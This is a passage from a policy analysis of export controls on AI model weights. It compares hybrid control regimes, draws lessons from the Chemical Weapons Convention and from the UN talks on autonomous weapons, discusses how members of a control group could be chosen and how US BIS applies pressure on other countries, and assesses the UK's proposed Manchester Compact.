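| An equally capable model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations | No licence | No change | No change |
| The army becomes a customer a year later | No new licence, unless officials made it a condition of the first | No new export, so no licence | The cloud company must ask permission |
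| The cloud company hides the army | Licence needed, but officials may grant it | No licence unless somebody finds out | No licence unless somebody finds out, but the company has signed a false statement |

The hybrid gives the most sensible results in the first three rows. It burdens developers more than a catch-all does, because they would have to file notifications for many harmless transfers, though a notification is much less onerous than a worldwide licence requirement. Its weak point is that the promise about future customers is hard to enforce. France cannot inspect a data centre in Singapore without Singapore's consent, and threatening to refuse the next version of the model works only if the company wants one. The group would need an agreement with the host country, or the developer would have to keep some technical means of seeing who uses its model.

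### What the Chemical Weapons Convention offers

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 with 193 member states, combines a purpose-based ban with lists of chemicals. It defines toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons unless they are intended for permitted purposes, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". This definition covers every toxic chemical, including ones that nobody has yet made.

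Governments and inspectors use the Chemical Weapons Convention's three schedules to decide which chemicals to monitor. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with few peaceful uses. A state may hold no more than a tonne of them in total, and may transfer them only to another member. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which manufacturers use in ink and which can be turned into mustard gas in one step. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in large amounts, such as phosgene. States declare the plants that make or use scheduled chemicals above set quantities, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects them.

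The purpose rule has covered chemicals that the lists left out. Chlorine is not on any schedule because water companies and factories everywhere need it, but using it as a weapon in Syria was still a violation. In 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent, which was not on the schedules then, but the attack was just as illegal as one with a listed agent such as sarin. Members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in 2019, the first change ever made to the schedules.

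A control on model weights could likewise combine a broad rule on purpose with a list of what developers must declare, as the hybrid above does. But the Convention's inspectors rely on quantities, and weights have no useful equivalent. A factory that buys 50 tonnes of thiodiglycol but needs only 10 to make its ink has to explain the other 40. One copy of a model is enough for any purpose, and the recipient can make more, so an inspector cannot compare what came in with what went out.

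Chemicals also keep their properties. Sarin is as dangerous now as it was in 1997, which is why the schedules could go 22 years without a change. A company can retrain a harmless model into a dangerous one in a few days, and better software can give an old model new abilities without changing its weights. The Convention's members agreed to give up chemical weapons altogether, whereas most states that might join an AI regime want AI for their own armed forces. Their rule would have to distinguish between armies, and members are much less likely to agree on that.

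The comparison with chemical plants works better for computing power. A data centre is a fixed site with a countable number of chips and an electricity bill, so inspectors could check declarations about it in roughly the same way.

The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons show that states can negotiate for years without agreement when they have to settle a definition first. Diplomats began discussing these weapons in Geneva in 2014, and a formal group of experts, which works by consensus, took over in 2017. In 2018 China proposed a narrow definition that covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started. The International Committee of the Red Cross has favoured a much broader one, which includes any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. At the end of 2025 the group still had only a provisional description. The dispute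 was partly about wording, but each definition also determined which weapons a state might have to give up. A compute threshold avoids vague terms like "autonomous", but governments could dispute a proposed number for the same reason, because they would know which of their companies were just above it.

### Who belongs, and who decides

The partner list of January 2025 is a poor model for choosing members. BIS picked the 18 countries itself and gave others no clear way to qualify. Seventeen of the 18 belong to Wassenaar, but the list left out 23 other members, not counting Russia, that had accepted the same common lists. Poland and India were among them. The list also left out Singapore and Israel, which follow Wassenaar's lists without being members.

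BIS's licence exception of September 2024 used a fairer test, because a country could qualify for a technology by adopting equivalent controls on it. A group could use the same test for weights. Members would exchange closed models freely, and any state that adopted and enforced the common rule could join. Governments would have a reason to copy the rule, as Singapore and Israel did with Wassenaar's lists, and members would have to explain any refusal. But a country can pass a good law and not enforce it, and officials elsewhere may notice only after a model's weights have leaked.

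The Commerce Department relied more on pressure in its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips. BIS warned that countries that "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for advanced chips and a lower status in the American export control system. BIS may also put the people and companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. In its summary of the rule, BIS does not say how much evasion a government must allow to count as tolerating it.

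There is a reasonable case for some threat of this kind. Weights are easy to copy, so one careless country could undo the others' work, and a state that profits from lax enforcement has little reason to change. But the United States wrote the rule without giving the affected countries a vote, and it alone would judge them and choose the penalty. In June it had also refused to exempt even close allies from its order on Anthropic's models. Governments that comply on these terms may stop when they find another supplier. A group would have a stronger claim to its members' compliance if they had helped write the rule and penalties needed the agreement of more than one state.

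American cooperation has become less predictable. SIPRI reports that Western states coordinated their arms embargoes on Russia less closely in 2025 because US policy changed. A partner that had adopted a list entry to match ECCN 4E091 in early 2025 would have been left enforcing it against its own companies after the United States stopped enforcing its own. A common rule should therefore include a procedure for withdrawal, which matters most for the member with the leading developers.

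### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, who succeeded Keir Starmer as British prime minister, is seeking a much broader agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported in September that he wanted to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to broker a global deal, with Britain as an honest broker. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, calls the proposed deal the Manchester Compact and gives it four "guardrails":

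- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI benefits the public and stays "out of the hands of bad actors".

Only the last of these is close to export control, and Burnham has not proposed a control list, a catch-all clause or a licence requirement for it. The Compact so far has aims but no published text. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so other governments have no British AI law to copy yet.

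Burnham faces American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a tight timetable, according to a Politico report summarised by the Greek news site Enikos (2026). The G20 works by consensus and Russia is a member, so an attempt to agree export rules there could fail, as attempts in Wassenaar have. But the G20 also includes China, whose developers publish most of the best open-weight models, and Brazil and Indonesia, two of the five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026 as diversion risks. In September, the United States and China set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), so they already cooperate a little on the second guardrail.

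The second and third guardrails could help export officials even if the G20 never discusses licences. Incident reports would help them decide which models to worry about, and independent checks would give partner governments figures that do not come only from the developer. A smaller group of states could then use that information to write its own export rule. Governments wrote their own rules for quantum computers when Russia blocked the common list.
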